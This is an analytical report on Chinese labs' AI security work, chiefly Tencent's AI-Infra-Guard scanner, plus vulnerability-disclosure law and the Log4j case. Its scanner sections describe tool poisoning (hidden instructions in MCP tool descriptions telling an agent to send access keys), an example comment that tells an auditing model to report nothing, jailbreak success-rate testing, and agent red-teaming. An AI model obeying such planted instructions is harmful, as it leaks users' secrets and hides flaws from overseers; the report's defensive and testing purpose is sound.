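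In September 2025, Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Time for an AI Health Check* presented an open-source tool with separate tests for models, the servers that run them, and agents' tools. The lab thanked other Tencent teams, including Keen Security Lab, for their help. A test of running agents followed in March 2026, according to Tencent's *A.I.G*, the guide published with the tool.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, explain the design. They divide an AI system into four layers and argue that each needs its own test, because the evidence for a weakness differs from layer to layer:

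| Layer | Example of a weakness | Where the evidence comes from | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Strangers can use a model server without logging in | Known signs, such as a version number | Fixed rules |
| Tools | A tool runs commands that a stranger sends | The meaning of code and descriptions | A language model reads the code |
| Agent behaviour | A customer-service agent reveals another customer's orders | The agent's replies and actions | Another agent talks to it |
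| Model | The model answers a harmful request when someone disguises it | The success rate over many attempts | Automatic attacks and a second model as judge |

Yang and colleagues recommend the test that uses the fewest resources while still providing the necessary evidence. A fixed rule can recognise an outdated server. A language model could too, but it would be slower and might give a different answer the next time. However, a fixed rule can't determine whether a model will refuse a request.

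This division of work is sensible, though the boundaries are less strict in practice. The lab's diagram of the infrastructure scan includes an agent that looks at web pages and assesses their risks, so that layer apparently does not rely only on fixed rules.

### An exposed model server

Suppose a company runs a language model with vLLM, an open-source server program, and anyone on its network can reach the server. A tester enters the server's address in AI-Infra-Guard. The scanner requests the main page and other addresses, then compares the replies with 107 identification rules. A rule might match a phrase in a page's title or a particular icon.

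Once the scanner has identified vLLM, it sends another request to find out the version, then checks that version against its list of known flaws. For example, if the version is 0.7.3 and the rule for one flaw covers all versions below 0.8.0, the scanner reports that flaw, with its severity and advice on how to fix it.

Yang and colleagues call this a version-based finding and distinguish it from two others, which rest on stronger or weaker evidence:

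| Finding | What the scanner has observed | How it can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The server hands over a file that appears to contain a password or key | The key may no longer work |
| Version-based | The program's version is on the list for a known flaw | The owner may have repaired the flaw without changing the version number |
| Inferred | The program is one that is known to have the flaw | This copy may not have it |

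In the example, the scanner would have a verified finding if the server also returned a settings file with a real access key. Yang and colleagues describe such a match as close to proof, but that depends on the rule. One of their rules looks for an agent's configuration file and accepts any reply in the correct data format, JSON. If the rule checks nothing else, a server that sends its error messages in JSON would also match.

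Of the 1,443 flaw rules, which cover 75 programs, 1,356 specify versions. The other 87 do not, so they produce inferred findings. If the scanner recognises a program but can't determine its version, it also applies that program's version-specific rules. Each program has about 19 rules on average, so a fully updated server that hides its version could receive a long list of warnings. Yang and colleagues claim that their rules produce almost no false alarms, but that can't be true in these cases. They chose to apply the rules this way because they preferred extra warnings to missed flaws.

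The scanner can also miss flaws because AI projects number their versions irregularly, and it has to convert each version to an ordinary version number before comparing it. For instance, it shortens "1.0.0rc1", a trial version of 1.0.0, to "1.0.0". If the developers fixed a flaw between the trial and final versions, a rule for versions below 1.0.0 would miss the trial version. The scanner also treats "latest" as higher than any number, although a copy downloaded as "latest" a year ago may be badly out of date.

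This layer is conventional security work, and the scanner can use nmap, a program that finds open services on a network. Zhuque Lab mainly contributed the list of AI programs and the signs that identify them, which older scanners mostly lacked. The tool's June 2026 guide lists over 100 programs and 1,600 known flaws, more than the technical report does. Yang and colleagues rightly note that such counts describe the scanner's scope, not how well it works.

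Tencent warns that AI-Infra-Guard has no login system and that nobody should run it on a public network. The servers the tool looks for have a similar weakness.

### Tool poisoning

Many agents find and use their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server gives the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it needs. The model reads the descriptions to decide which tool to use.

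In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. The description of a share-price tool might include an instruction to read a file of access keys first and send its contents with the request. The tool's code could still look up the price correctly, and the user might see only the price. The agent would reveal the keys because it treated the description as trustworthy.

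This resembles an adversarial example, but a person can read the instruction, and the attacker can write it without calculating a gradient. The harm is also greater than that of a wrong label, because the agent can act on the instruction with all the permissions its owner gave it.

Yang and colleagues use the term "tool poisoning" inconsistently. They first define it as a malicious description, as above. In their list of the auditor's rules, it means tampering with the results a tool returns, and hidden instructions in descriptions come under "tool shadowing". Anyone comparing counts of tool poisoning from different scanners would have to check which definition each one uses.

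To find such flaws, AI-Infra-Guard gives a language model access to the tool's source code. The model first gets an overview of the project, then looks for flaws, and finally reviews the possible flaws it found. It can open and search files, so it can follow a value from one part of the program to another. One of its ten rules covers command injection, in which a tool passes untrusted text to a function that runs commands. Programmers have made this mistake for decades, and older analysis programs such as CodeQL can also find it. A language model is more clearly needed to judge whether a tool's description matches what its code does.

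The lab writes these rules in ordinary language. Each one defines a flaw, gives typical signs in the code and lists cases that the model should not report. Language models tend to report too much, so Yang and colleagues devote much of each rule to these exceptions. They also tell the auditor to ignore or downgrade flaws that an attacker can't trigger over a network.

If the source code is not available, the auditor can connect to a running server, read the descriptions and call the tools with test inputs. It then judges only the replies, because it wrote the requests itself. If it sends a request meant to trick a database, for example, a reply containing the database's contents shows that the flaw is real.

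### Instructions aimed at the scanner

The auditor is a language model too, so an attacker can try to deceive it. The attacker might add a comment to a malicious tool, claiming that experts have approved the code and telling the auditor to finish without reporting anything. This is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions reach a model through material it was only supposed to process.

AI-Infra-Guard's instructions tell the auditing model to treat all code and replies as data. The model should never follow orders in them, drop a finding because of them or stop early, and it should watch for encoded or invisible text. These rules help only if the model follows them, and the attacker is trying to make it break them.

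The software around the model is a stronger barrier. It records files and replies as material to analyze, and they can't directly create new tasks or end the scan. The program that opens files also refuses any path outside the project, so a deceived auditor can't use it to read the tester's private files. But Yang and colleagues describe this check only for that program, and the auditor can also run system commands.

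Even a perfect barrier of this kind would not protect the auditor's judgement, because the model decides whether code is dangerous and when its work is complete. If a comment misleads the model into treating a flaw as harmless, the model may leave the flaw out without breaking any of the software's limits. Yang and colleagues did not report how often such deception succeeds.

According to its announcements, the lab strengthened these protections in May 2026, after it had published two large scans. In September 2025, it reported over 4,000 risks and flaws in thousands of MCP projects, and in April 2026 it reported on more than 50,000 skills, which are add-on packages for agents. A malicious package may have been more likely to deceive the scanner in those scans than it would be now.

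### The scanner's measured results

Most of the technical report explains how AI-Infra-Guard works, and it gives detection rates only for the part that checks skills. A skill usually contains written instructions for the agent, along with scripts and settings. The scanner looks for differences between a skill's stated purpose and what it does. Reading a file of passwords, for example, may be normal for a program that manages settings but is suspicious for a calculator.

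The scanner examines a skill without running it and classifies it as normal, suspicious or malicious. It can also check download addresses and files against Tencent Cloud's reputation data. A small independent team would struggle to collect such data, so the lab benefits here from belonging to a large company.

To test the scanner, the lab built SkillTrustBench, a collection of 5,520 cases selected from 62,652 skills. It then ran the same scanner with nine different language models. Four of the results are:

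| Language model | Dangerous skills found | Harmless skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.7% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.2% | 3.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% | 18.7% |

These rates are high, but the test probably didn't use the whole collection. All nine false-alarm rates are multiples of 1/166, and all nine detection rates are multiples of 1/390. This fits a test of 166 harmless and 390 dangerous skills, or 556 in total, about a tenth of the collection. In a test of that size, Claude Opus 4.6 would have missed one dangerous skill and wrongly flagged 11 harmless ones.

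About 70% of those test cases would be dangerous, which is surely far more than on a normal marketplace. If 100 of 10,000 skills were dangerous, the scanner with Claude Opus 4.6 would find nearly all of them but also flag about 656 harmless ones, so only 13% of its warnings would be correct. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it would find 96 and wrongly flag about 119, so 45% of its warnings would be correct. A marketplace might therefore prefer Gemini 3.5 Flash, though the lab ranked it third and Claude Opus 4.6 first.

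Yang and colleagues conclude that a better language model improves detection without any change to the scanner's rules. The results only partly support this. GPT 5.5 ranked last of the nine models because it raised many false alarms, behind models that their makers sell as fast and cheap.

The lab built both the scanner and the test. It regularly collects the scanner's mistakes and adjusts the rules, but the report doesn't say whether the lab excluded the test cases from this process. If they were included, the scanner would do worse on new skills than on the test. The test compares language models inside one scanner, so it doesn't show whether AI-Infra-Guard is better than other scanners.

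No independent test supports the lab's claims about the other parts. Yang and colleagues gave no detection rate for the tool auditor or the conversations with agents, and no measured false-alarm rate for the infrastructure rules. Their claim that no other open-source tool covers all four layers rests on their own comparison with selected tools, which lists each tool's functions but not how many flaws it finds. The lab also mentions that Black Hat selected the tool for its Arsenal programme, where developers demonstrate their software, and that the AI company DeepSeek recommends it, but neither fact measures how well the tool works.

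### Testing a running agent by talking to it

Some weaknesses appear only when an agent is in use, so AI-Infra-Guard includes an attacking agent that talks to the target as a customer would. It first finds out what the target can do, then tests whether the target reveals secrets, misuses its tools, obeys instructions hidden in a document or gives a user access to someone else's data.

Every message costs money, so the attacker starts with simple requests and tries harder only if the target refuses. For the same reason, it stops looking for a type of weakness once it has confirmed one example. The owner therefore learns about only one weakness of that type and, after fixing it, would have to test again for others.

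The attacker looks for evidence that does not depend on a language model's judgment. To test whether an agent will open addresses it shouldn't, the attacker puts a secret word on a web page and tries to get the agent to fetch the page. If the word appears in the reply, the agent must have opened the page. To test for hidden instructions, the attacker plants an instruction to end the reply with a certain marker and checks whether the marker is there.

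The second test is less realistic than the first. The attacker puts the supposed document and the hidden order into a single message, so the target receives both from the user. An agent might reasonably obey an order from its user but ignore the same words on a web page it opened itself. The test could therefore indicate a weakness the agent doesn't have in normal use.

Leaked secrets can also be hard to verify. Yang and colleagues count them as objective evidence, but language models can invent a plausible key or set of instructions. The system's owner can compare the output with the real key or instructions, but an outside tester usually can't. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that access to other people's data is the hardest weakness to judge, because the tester has to know what the user was allowed to see.

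Several of these tests check for flaws that hackers have long exploited in websites, such as ways to make them open private files or run commands. With an agent, the attacker makes the request in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out with its own permissions. A tester with a hacking background will know which files and commands to try, but must also learn how a model responds to persuasion.

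### Measuring how often a model refuses

The last layer is the model itself. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a model that refuses a plainly worded request may answer a disguised one. The lab's 2025 post compares the filters companies place in front of their models to a schoolchild supervising a doctoral student. A filter is usually a smaller, cheaper model, so it may not understand a disguised request that the main model understands.

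AI-Infra-Guard measures this with three models. One rewrites harmful requests, the model under test answers them, and a third judges whether each answer is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer. The requests come from 16 collections with 7,248 entries in total. Two collections make up 74% of the entries, so they would dominate a simple average.

A success rate also has a margin of error, which matters in the smaller collections. If a model gives harmful answers to 12 of 100 requests, its rate is 12%, plus or minus about 6 points at 95% confidence, so a model with a rate of 16% may not be worse. In the largest collection, which has 3,030 requests, the margin would be about 1 point.

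The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. Two models' rates are therefore comparable only if the tester made the same number of attempts on each.

The judge can add further errors. If it wrongly marks 5% of safe answers as harmful, it would add about four to the 12 harmful answers in the example and raise the rate to 16%. Yang and colleagues did not report how often their judge is wrong or publish results for any model.

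This layer has the least in common with conventional hacking and the most with the attacks on image classifiers. Zhuque Lab mainly brought existing methods together. Yang and colleagues say that they built this part on another project's open-source software and that many of the attacks come from published research.

### The flaws credited to the lab

Zhuque Lab says that Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, publicly thanked it for help with critical flaws. Its website doesn't name the flaws or give their catalogue numbers, so the claim rests on the lab's word, and it is unclear how many of the flaws involved AI. The flaws Blade Team found are much easier to check because TensorFlow publicly credits the team.

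The scanner's rules are further evidence of the lab's own discoveries. Yang and colleagues write that one of the inferred findings concerns an "internal zero-day", apparently a flaw that the lab knew about before the public did. A rule like this gives the program's users an early warning, but because the scanner is open source, attackers can also learn from it which program to examine. The lab has to weigh these effects when it decides what to publish, and Chinese law limits what it may disclose before a flaw is repaired.

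## Reporting flaws under company policy and Chinese law

Before 2021, a Chinese lab that found a flaw in a foreign product could largely decide whom to tell. The government ran databases of flaws but received only what people volunteered, according to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The way Keen and Baidu's X-Lab handled their results in those years therefore reflects their employers' interests more than the law.

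### Tesla's replies and the refused bounty

Keen practiced coordinated disclosure, which means telling a product's maker about a flaw and giving it time to fix the flaw before publication. The lab reported both of its attack chains to Tesla and published the technical details about a year after each attack. In March 2019, it included Tesla's replies in the post announcing the wiper, lane and gamepad experiments. In one reply, Tesla said it had "never seen a single customer ever affected" by any of the research.

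The wiper and lane experiments did not fit this procedure well. Waiting to publish protects customers only if a fix is coming, and Tesla considered neither result a real danger. Keen told the company, got its comments and published without a fix.

In the same post, Keen Security Lab said it had been building partnerships with car makers and other manufacturers since 2015. That may explain why it gave Tesla so much room to object, since car makers considering a partnership could see that they would be allowed to respond. But a lab without business interests might also print a manufacturer's reply out of fairness.

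Tencent also still owned Tesla shares, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent-backed hackers who drew praise from Elon Musk once revealed flaws*. Tencent therefore had a financial reason not to embarrass Tesla, but Keen published the lane experiment anyway. Musk replied publicly, "Solid work by Keen, as usual".

Tesla runs a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. In the statement that InsideEVs reprinted, Tesla praised the 2019 report but ruled it ineligible for an award, without giving a reason. This may have been because Tesla had already fixed the flaw that gave Keen root access, or because it did not accept that stickers on a road were a security problem.

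Conventional exploitation could pay very well at the time. Benincasa reports that Google paid $112,000 in 2018 for an exploit chain that broke into its Pixel phone remotely, and that Microsoft paid $200,000 in 2021 for a flaw in its virtualisation software. Both awards went to researchers at Qihoo 360. A freelance hacker would have had little financial reason to spend months misleading a car's neural network. Keen's researchers worked for Tencent, so they could do this research without a bounty.

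### Baidu's disclaimer

Zhong and colleagues opened their 2018 slides on deceiving object detectors with a disclaimer. They wrote that the talk did not target any commercial self-driving system, that they would not comment on weaknesses in existing ones, and that all their results were proofs of concept. To explain why the subject mattered, they then showed slides about unintended acceleration in Toyota cars and a car that had run into the back of a fire truck.

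The disclaimer was accurate, because the team had attacked YOLOv3, a public model. It would have been just as accurate without the promise to make no comment on existing systems. The team probably included that promise because any such comment would have concerned either Baidu's own Apollo or the products of competitors and possible partners.

Baidu does not seem to have banned such criticism altogether. A year later, two Baidu Research employees co-wrote the lidar study, which named Apollo as its target.

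### From foreign contests to domestic ones

Foreign makers also learned of flaws through Pwn2Own, whose organisers pass the winning attacks on to the companies concerned. Cary and Del Rosso write that in 2017 China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, prohibited researchers from travelling to such contests. Chinese teams did not compete at Pwn2Own in Vancouver the following spring. It is less clear how formal the order was, since a South China Morning Post headline from March 2018 used the weaker word "discourages".

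In 2017, the head of Qihoo 360 had given a reason for the ban when he called software flaws "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". Chaitin, a Beijing security company, told a newspaper that it would now give priority to the CNNVD, a database of flaws run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

Chinese hackers could still compete at home. Cary and Benincasa counted more than 120 hacking contests held in China since 2004. Many such contests use prepared puzzles, which train people but do not uncover flaws in real products. The Tianfu Cup, which began in 2018, took over the role of Pwn2Own, with entrants trying to break into real software and devices. The government also backed contests for programs that find, exploit and repair flaws automatically (Cary, 2021, *Robot Hacking Games*).

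Benincasa found that nobody tried to break into an iPhone or a Google Pixel at Pwn2Own in 2022 or 2023, which ended a 15-year run of attacks on Apple products there. He thinks the absence of the Chinese teams is a more likely explanation than the phones having become unbreakable. If he is right, Apple and Google lost reports that they would otherwise have received for the price of a prize.

In 2024, someone published internal files of i-Soon, a company that hacked for the Chinese government. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that employees discussed a request to the Ministry of Public Security for flaws found at the Tianfu Cup. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council, who studied the files, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The discussion shows that i-Soon expected the ministry to have these flaws, but it doesn't prove that i-Soon received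 them.

### What the 2021 regulations require

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities on 12 July 2021. The rules took effect on 1 September. According to a law firm's review, *《网络产品安全漏洞管理规定》简评* (Duan and Xie, 2021), the rules set duties for companies that provide hardware or software, network operators, and anyone who finds, collects or publishes flaws.

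The industry ministry had released a draft two years earlier, which DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019) translates. The final rules are stricter in some ways and looser in others:

| | Draft of June 2019 | Rules from September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's report to the industry ministry | Within five days, if users or partners have to act | Within two days |
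| Repair | Within 90 days for a product, 10 days for a service | Promptly |
| Publication by the finder | Only after a repair or another protective measure | Only after a repair, unless the finder coordinates with the maker and the ministry |
| Telling foreign parties | No separate rule | Only the product's maker, before publication |

The two-day limit applies to the company that provides the product. According to SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, the company must send the product's name, model and version, along with the flaw's technical characteristics, possible harm and range. SESEC's list does not include a working attack. Article 6, as quoted in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, only "encourages" people who find a flaw to tell the provider.

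Several summaries make the finder's duty sound much stricter. Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) says that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, also includes researchers among those who must report.

In many cases, the result is the same. If Keen had reported its 2016 chain to Tesla under these rules, Tesla, which sells cars in China, would have had to inform the ministry within two days. Tesla released its update within ten days of Keen's report, so the ministry could have known about the flaws for about eight days before they were fixed. If Keen had told nobody, Tesla would not have had to report anything.

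Article 4, as The Hacker News (2021) quotes it, forbids people to "illegally" collect, sell or publish information about flaws, and Duan and Xie's Chinese summary contains the same word. Collecting and publishing such information therefore remains legal within the limits that the other articles set. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* omits this qualifier and summarises the article as making it illegal to "collect, sell, or publish" the information, which would outlaw the labs' work altogether.

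Those limits would have affected some of the labs' earlier publications. Finders are barred from releasing code that shows how to exploit a flaw, and Keen's 2019 report contained a script for breaking into the Autopilot computer. They are also barred from exaggerating a flaw's severity, as Tencent probably did with Blade Team's first TensorFlow flaw. Zhuque Lab names companies that thanked it but not the flaws it reported. The rules hardly explain this, since a finder may publish a flaw once it has been repaired.

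Even if a Chinese team could travel to Pwn2Own, entering an unpublished flaw there would break the rules, because the contest's organiser is foreign and is not the product's maker.

### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

Within three months, a case at Alibaba tested how the rules applied to a company that finds a flaw in someone else's software. The flaw was in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to record events. If a record contained text in a certain form, the library treated the text as an instruction to fetch data from an address and could then run code from there. An attacker could take over a server by typing such text into a search box or login form, if the server recorded it.

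Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud's security team reported the flaw on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, as is normal in coordinated disclosure. The flaw became widely known on 9 and 10 December. The industry ministry later said it had heard about the flaw on 9 December, from a different organisation. If the two-day limit applied to Alibaba Cloud, it expired on 26 November.

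On 22 December, ZDNet reported that the ministry had suspended its partnership with Alibaba Cloud. The partnership, on the ministry's platform for sharing information about threats and flaws, was suspended for six months. According to Chinese press reports, the ministry complained in its notice that Alibaba Cloud had not promptly informed the telecommunications authorities and had not effectively supported the ministry's work on vulnerabilities. Alibaba Cloud responded that it had not at first recognised how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve.

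Cary and Del Rosso conclude from the case that researchers "seem" to have to report flaws in other companies' code to the ministry too. They describe the duty as covering a company's own products and the products it uses. Alibaba Cloud sold services built on Java software, so it could have been a provider of affected products as well as the finder of the flaw, in which case it missed a legal deadline.

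But the ministry suspended a partnership and did not announce a fine, which suggests a narrower explanation. Companies that join the ministry's platform promise to help it, and the second complaint in the notice concerned that promise. A university researcher without such an agreement might have faced no consequences for telling only Apache.

Under either explanation, Alibaba Cloud committed no offence by reporting the flaw to Apache. The rules allow anyone who finds a flaw to tell a foreign maker, and they require a company that finds one in a component of its product to notify the component's maker immediately. The ministry faulted Alibaba Cloud for not reporting the flaw to the ministry as well. Other Chinese companies could reduce their risk by informing the ministry whenever they informed a foreign maker, whether or not the law required it.

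### Whether an adversarial example is a vulnerability

The lawmakers clearly had flaws like Log4j in mind, but it is less clear whether Keen would now have to treat its road-sticker attack the same way. The regulations concern "weaknesses or flaws" in "software, hardware, or organizational processes", according to The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first*. A neural network that mistakes three stickers for a lane line has a weakness and is part of the car's software. Keen could also have provided every item the ministry asks for, from the model and software version to the possible harm.

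The Chinese national standard *Guidelines for categorization and classification of cybersecurity vulnerability* (2020) does not mention trained models in its definition of scope. Duan and Xie also do not mention them in their summary of who and what the regulations cover, but neither text excludes them.

The main argument against applying the rules to adversarial examples is that the rules depend on a repair being available. Finders must wait for one before they publish, and makers must provide one promptly. Jing and colleagues presented their lane study a few weeks before the rules took effect, without any sign of a fix from Tesla. If they had presented it a month later and the stickers had counted as a vulnerability, they would have had to coordinate with Tesla and the ministry or wait for a repair that might never come.

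X-Lab's attack on YOLOv3 raises a different problem, because many people had copied the model, so there was no single product to repair. A strict reading of the rules would also threaten attack toolkits such as Baidu's AdvBox.

The labs' later behaviour suggests that they did not read the rules so strictly. Alibaba AAIG, for example, published the code for the 2022 *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, but the targets were research models, so this does not show what a lab may publish about a car on sale. A maker that sees no real danger in an attack, as Tesla saw none in the stickers, has no reason to report it to the ministry.

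The ministry has also funded car research. In a 2021 project, it paid for at least 61 research contracts on the security of connected vehicles, according to Cary and Del Rosso. A lab at the security company Qi An Xin probably received six of them. Its researchers published some of their methods, including attacks on Teslas, and one of the posts that Cary and Del Rosso cite has a title about deceiving driver-assistance systems. The lab must report new flaws to the ministry's vehicle database but can choose whether to tell the manufacturer. Keen, by contrast, reported the flaws it found to Tesla first.

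### How a report could reach an intelligence service

The industry ministry does not hack foreign computers, so critics have to explain how its information would get to people who do. Cary and Del Rosso trace this path:

maker → industry ministry's platform → CNCERT/CC, the national emergency team → its database, the CNVD → the database's partner organisations

The regulations require the ministry to pass reports to CNCERT/CC and the Ministry of Public Security. The CNVD's charter provides for sharing data with partners, which are supposed to use it to protect their customers. These partners include the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau and Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem.

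In an interview with The Record, Dakota Cary compared China's system to a hypothetical American one in which companies had to report flaws to CISA, the US agency for protecting computer networks, and the government then told the CIA and the NSA to become partners in CISA's database.

The evidence for this path is weaker toward its end. Cary and Del Rosso document who belongs to the database and what its charter permits, but they do not trace any particular unrepaired flaw from a maker's report to a break-in. They also say they cannot confirm whether security companies can see every report in the ministry's system.

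They cite earlier behaviour to support the last step. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates and concluded that the intelligence service's database, the CNNVD, had probably delayed publishing serious flaws while hackers used them. The CNNVD later removed its older data from its website. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state groups were using more previously unknown flaws, and called the new rules a "likely" cause. As Cary and Del Rosso note, the evidence covered less than a year.

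Benincasa describes a division of labour that would make such a path useful. Well-known researchers look for flaws, and contractors such as i-Soon carry out the operations. The researchers may never learn what happened to their findings. He writes that there is usually no clear evidence directly linking these researchers to state hacking.

A flaw reported at a public event can also reach attackers without going through official channels. Risky Business' *How China's Cyber Ecosystem Feeds Off Its Superstar Hackers* refers to two known cases in which hackers used flaws soon after a contest or conference. The targets were Uyghurs and Hong Kong pro-democracy groups, both of which the Chinese government regards as threats. These targets make a connection to the state likely, but two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

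### Defensive uses and the number of reports

The Strategist accepts that the rules create opportunities for attackers but argues that commentators have overlooked their defensive purpose. A duty to repair flaws promptly would help customers of careless Chinese software companies. Cary and Del Rosso also see a benefit for defenders, since security companies that could read the reports could block attacks on their customers before a repair was ready.

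They doubt that defence is the whole explanation, because makers usually repair flaws too quickly for a government to do much with an early warning. They cite an average repair time of nine days in 2018 and 2019, which would leave the ministry a week if it received a report on the second day. But attackers would have the same short period to turn a written description into a working attack, and Keen needed several months for its first Tesla chain. Early access is therefore most valuable for flaws that makers repair slowly or that customers fail to patch.

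If Chinese researchers had stopped telling foreign companies about flaws, the numbers of reports should have fallen. Benincasa counted them for three American companies:

| Company | Chinese reports per month, 2017–2020 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 18 | 22 (2021–2023) |
| Apple | 6 | 11 (2021 to January 2022) |
| Google (Android) | 19 | 19 (average for 2017–2023) |

The figures show no general collapse in reporting, though Apple's are weak evidence because only five of the 13 later months fell under the new rules. The figures also do not refute Cary and Del Rosso's main claim, because a flaw that a researcher reports to Microsoft can still reach the ministry two days later if Microsoft follows the rules. The makers and the Chinese state could both be receiving more reports.

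By contrast, the number of industrial control system flaws published by the CNVD fell from a few hundred a year in 2018–2020 to ten in 2022. These systems run factories and power plants. One foreign manufacturer told Cary and Del Rosso that it now received far fewer reports from China, although it was reporting flaws in its own products to the ministry. This is one company's account, and part of the drop in published flaws may be due to the CNVD waiting for repairs. Still, the evidence suggests that some makers are losing information that researchers used to give them.

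### What is known about the three companies

Benincasa places Tencent in the top tier of companies that support the CNNVD, the intelligence service's database. According to the database's handbook, a company in this tier must employ at least 20 people who look for flaws and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Tencent would therefore have had to submit flaws regularly to an organisation under the Ministry of State Security.

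The CNNVD does not publish which company submitted a flaw, so outsiders cannot tell whether any came from Tencent's Keen, Blade Team or Zhuque Lab, or whether any were in Western products. Cary and Del Rosso's figure of at least 1,955 flaws a year from all 151 supporting companies does not show this either, because they calculated it from the membership requirements.

Benincasa also describes Tencent and Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, as having more strained relationships with the state than Qihoo 360 or Qi An Xin. Reports from Tencent's teams to Apple, Google and Microsoft fell sharply from 2021. Benincasa thinks US sanctions and researchers' moves to other companies are the likely reasons for the decline at Tencent and Qihoo 360, though the timing would also fit a lab that had begun to keep its findings in China.

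The Log4j case is evidence that Alibaba did not automatically pass flaws to the state, since the ministry heard about one of the most serious flaws in years from somebody else. The suspension shows that the ministry wanted this to change. Baidu's researchers continued to publish abroad after the rules took effect, for example in their AIModel-Mutator talk in late 2021.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

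More recent criticism covers the trade in flaws as well as the duty to report them. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash exploit and burn*, argues that since 2016 China has turned the East Asian market for unknown flaws into a supply for its military and intelligence services. She contrasts this with the United States, which buys flaws through a fragmented and cautious system. She recommends that the United States compete, partly by funding its own hacking clubs and contests. This would not necessarily benefit the makers of the flawed products, because a government that buys a flaw to use it has a reason not to report it.

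DeSombre Bernsen also points out in this Atlantic Council report that different researchers increasingly find the same flaws, so a government can almost never be sure that it alone knows about a particular flaw. This weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret, since a rival may already be using it against the country's own computers. She adds that China's offensive hacking industry is already closely integrated with its AI institutions. Her statement covers the industry as a whole and does not connect the AI research at Tencent, Baidu or Alibaba with state hacking.

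China amended its Cybersecurity Law in 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the new version. The vulnerability regulations remain part of the legal framework, and *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for companies, lists them alongside the amended law (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

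## Who was hired, what they studied and what became of the labs

Chinese law limits what the labs may publish about a flaw, but the companies decide whom to hire and what to study. Keen Security Lab kept its car hackers when it turned to neural networks, and later had them work with university researchers. Baidu's X-Lab relied more on people who already knew machine learning, and Alibaba looked for such people through public contests.

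### Car hackers at Keen, machine-learning specialists at Baidu

Keen published its 2019 Autopilot report under the lab's name, so the 2021 lane paper is better evidence of who did this kind of work. Its authors included two of the Tesla hackers, Sen Nie and Yuefeng Du; three people from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University; and Ting Wang of Pennsylvania State University. One of the three from Hong Kong, Pengfei Jing, also belonged to Keen. Another, Xiapu Luo, was the corresponding author, usually a senior researcher who answers questions about a paper.

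The academics may have brought knowledge of machine learning, but Keen had already misled the same lane detection two years earlier. Hackers could have done that without much training in machine learning, because a particle swarm needs only a score for each image. To get that score, the team had to reverse-engineer the car's software, which Jing and colleagues did with IDA Pro, a program for studying compiled code. The mathematics was probably not a great obstacle either, since half of the original Keen Team had studied mathematics, according to its co-founder.

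X-Lab's printed patch required more machine learning because the team calculated gradients through all of YOLOv3. The speakers' biographies in *Perception Deception Physical Adversarial Attack Challenges* (Wei, Jia and Xu) show how some of them came to machine learning. Zhenyu Zhong had worked for Microsoft and McAfee, where he used it to detect malware, intrusions, malicious web addresses and spam. Spammers rewrite their messages until a filter lets them through, so he had probably dealt with people trying to mislead a model long before he attacked one himself.

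Weilin Xu, a doctoral student at the University of Virginia, had developed a way to generate adversarial examples and a defence called feature squeezing, which removes detail that a model doesn't need. For example, a program can round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32. If an attacker has changed a value by 2, the rounding usually removes the change.

Yunhan Jia had a more conventional background. He wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan on the security of phones, connected devices and self-driving cars, and had found that open network ports in apps exposed millions of Android devices to remote attacks. Tao Wei, the head of the lab, also came from software security. Zhong and colleagues listed AI security and system security side by side on their slides, and five of the six projects they linked to were system software.

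X-Lab therefore combined expertise in software flaws and adversarial examples. Xu, the team's specialist in adversarial examples, was an intern that summer, not a hire. He also had some experience with software flaws, having helped write the 2017 paper on ordinary bugs in machine-learning frameworks.

The backgrounds of a few authors and speakers show that Keen's hackers stayed involved when the lab attacked neural networks, and that X-Lab could draw on machine learning experience from outside Baidu. There are too few of them to show how many people with each background a lab employed.

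### Contests as a hiring ground

Tencent built a lab by merging its own staff with Keen Team, which had won at the Pwn2Own hacking contest. Alibaba later used a contest to look for individual recruits, offering the 20 best teams in one of its 2021 contests a fast track to graduate recruitment. At eight people per team, as many as 160 contestants could have qualified.

The offer promised a faster application but did not guarantee a job, and it doesn't show how many people Alibaba went on to hire. Qilong Zhang, a winner of the white-box contest, became an intern there, though possibly not because of the contest.

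Alibaba also benefited from contestants who never applied for jobs there. Tianchi's rules required winners to hand over their models, code and other resources, so the company received working attacks and the names of the people who wrote them. The prize money for that round was $100,000, probably for both contests combined.

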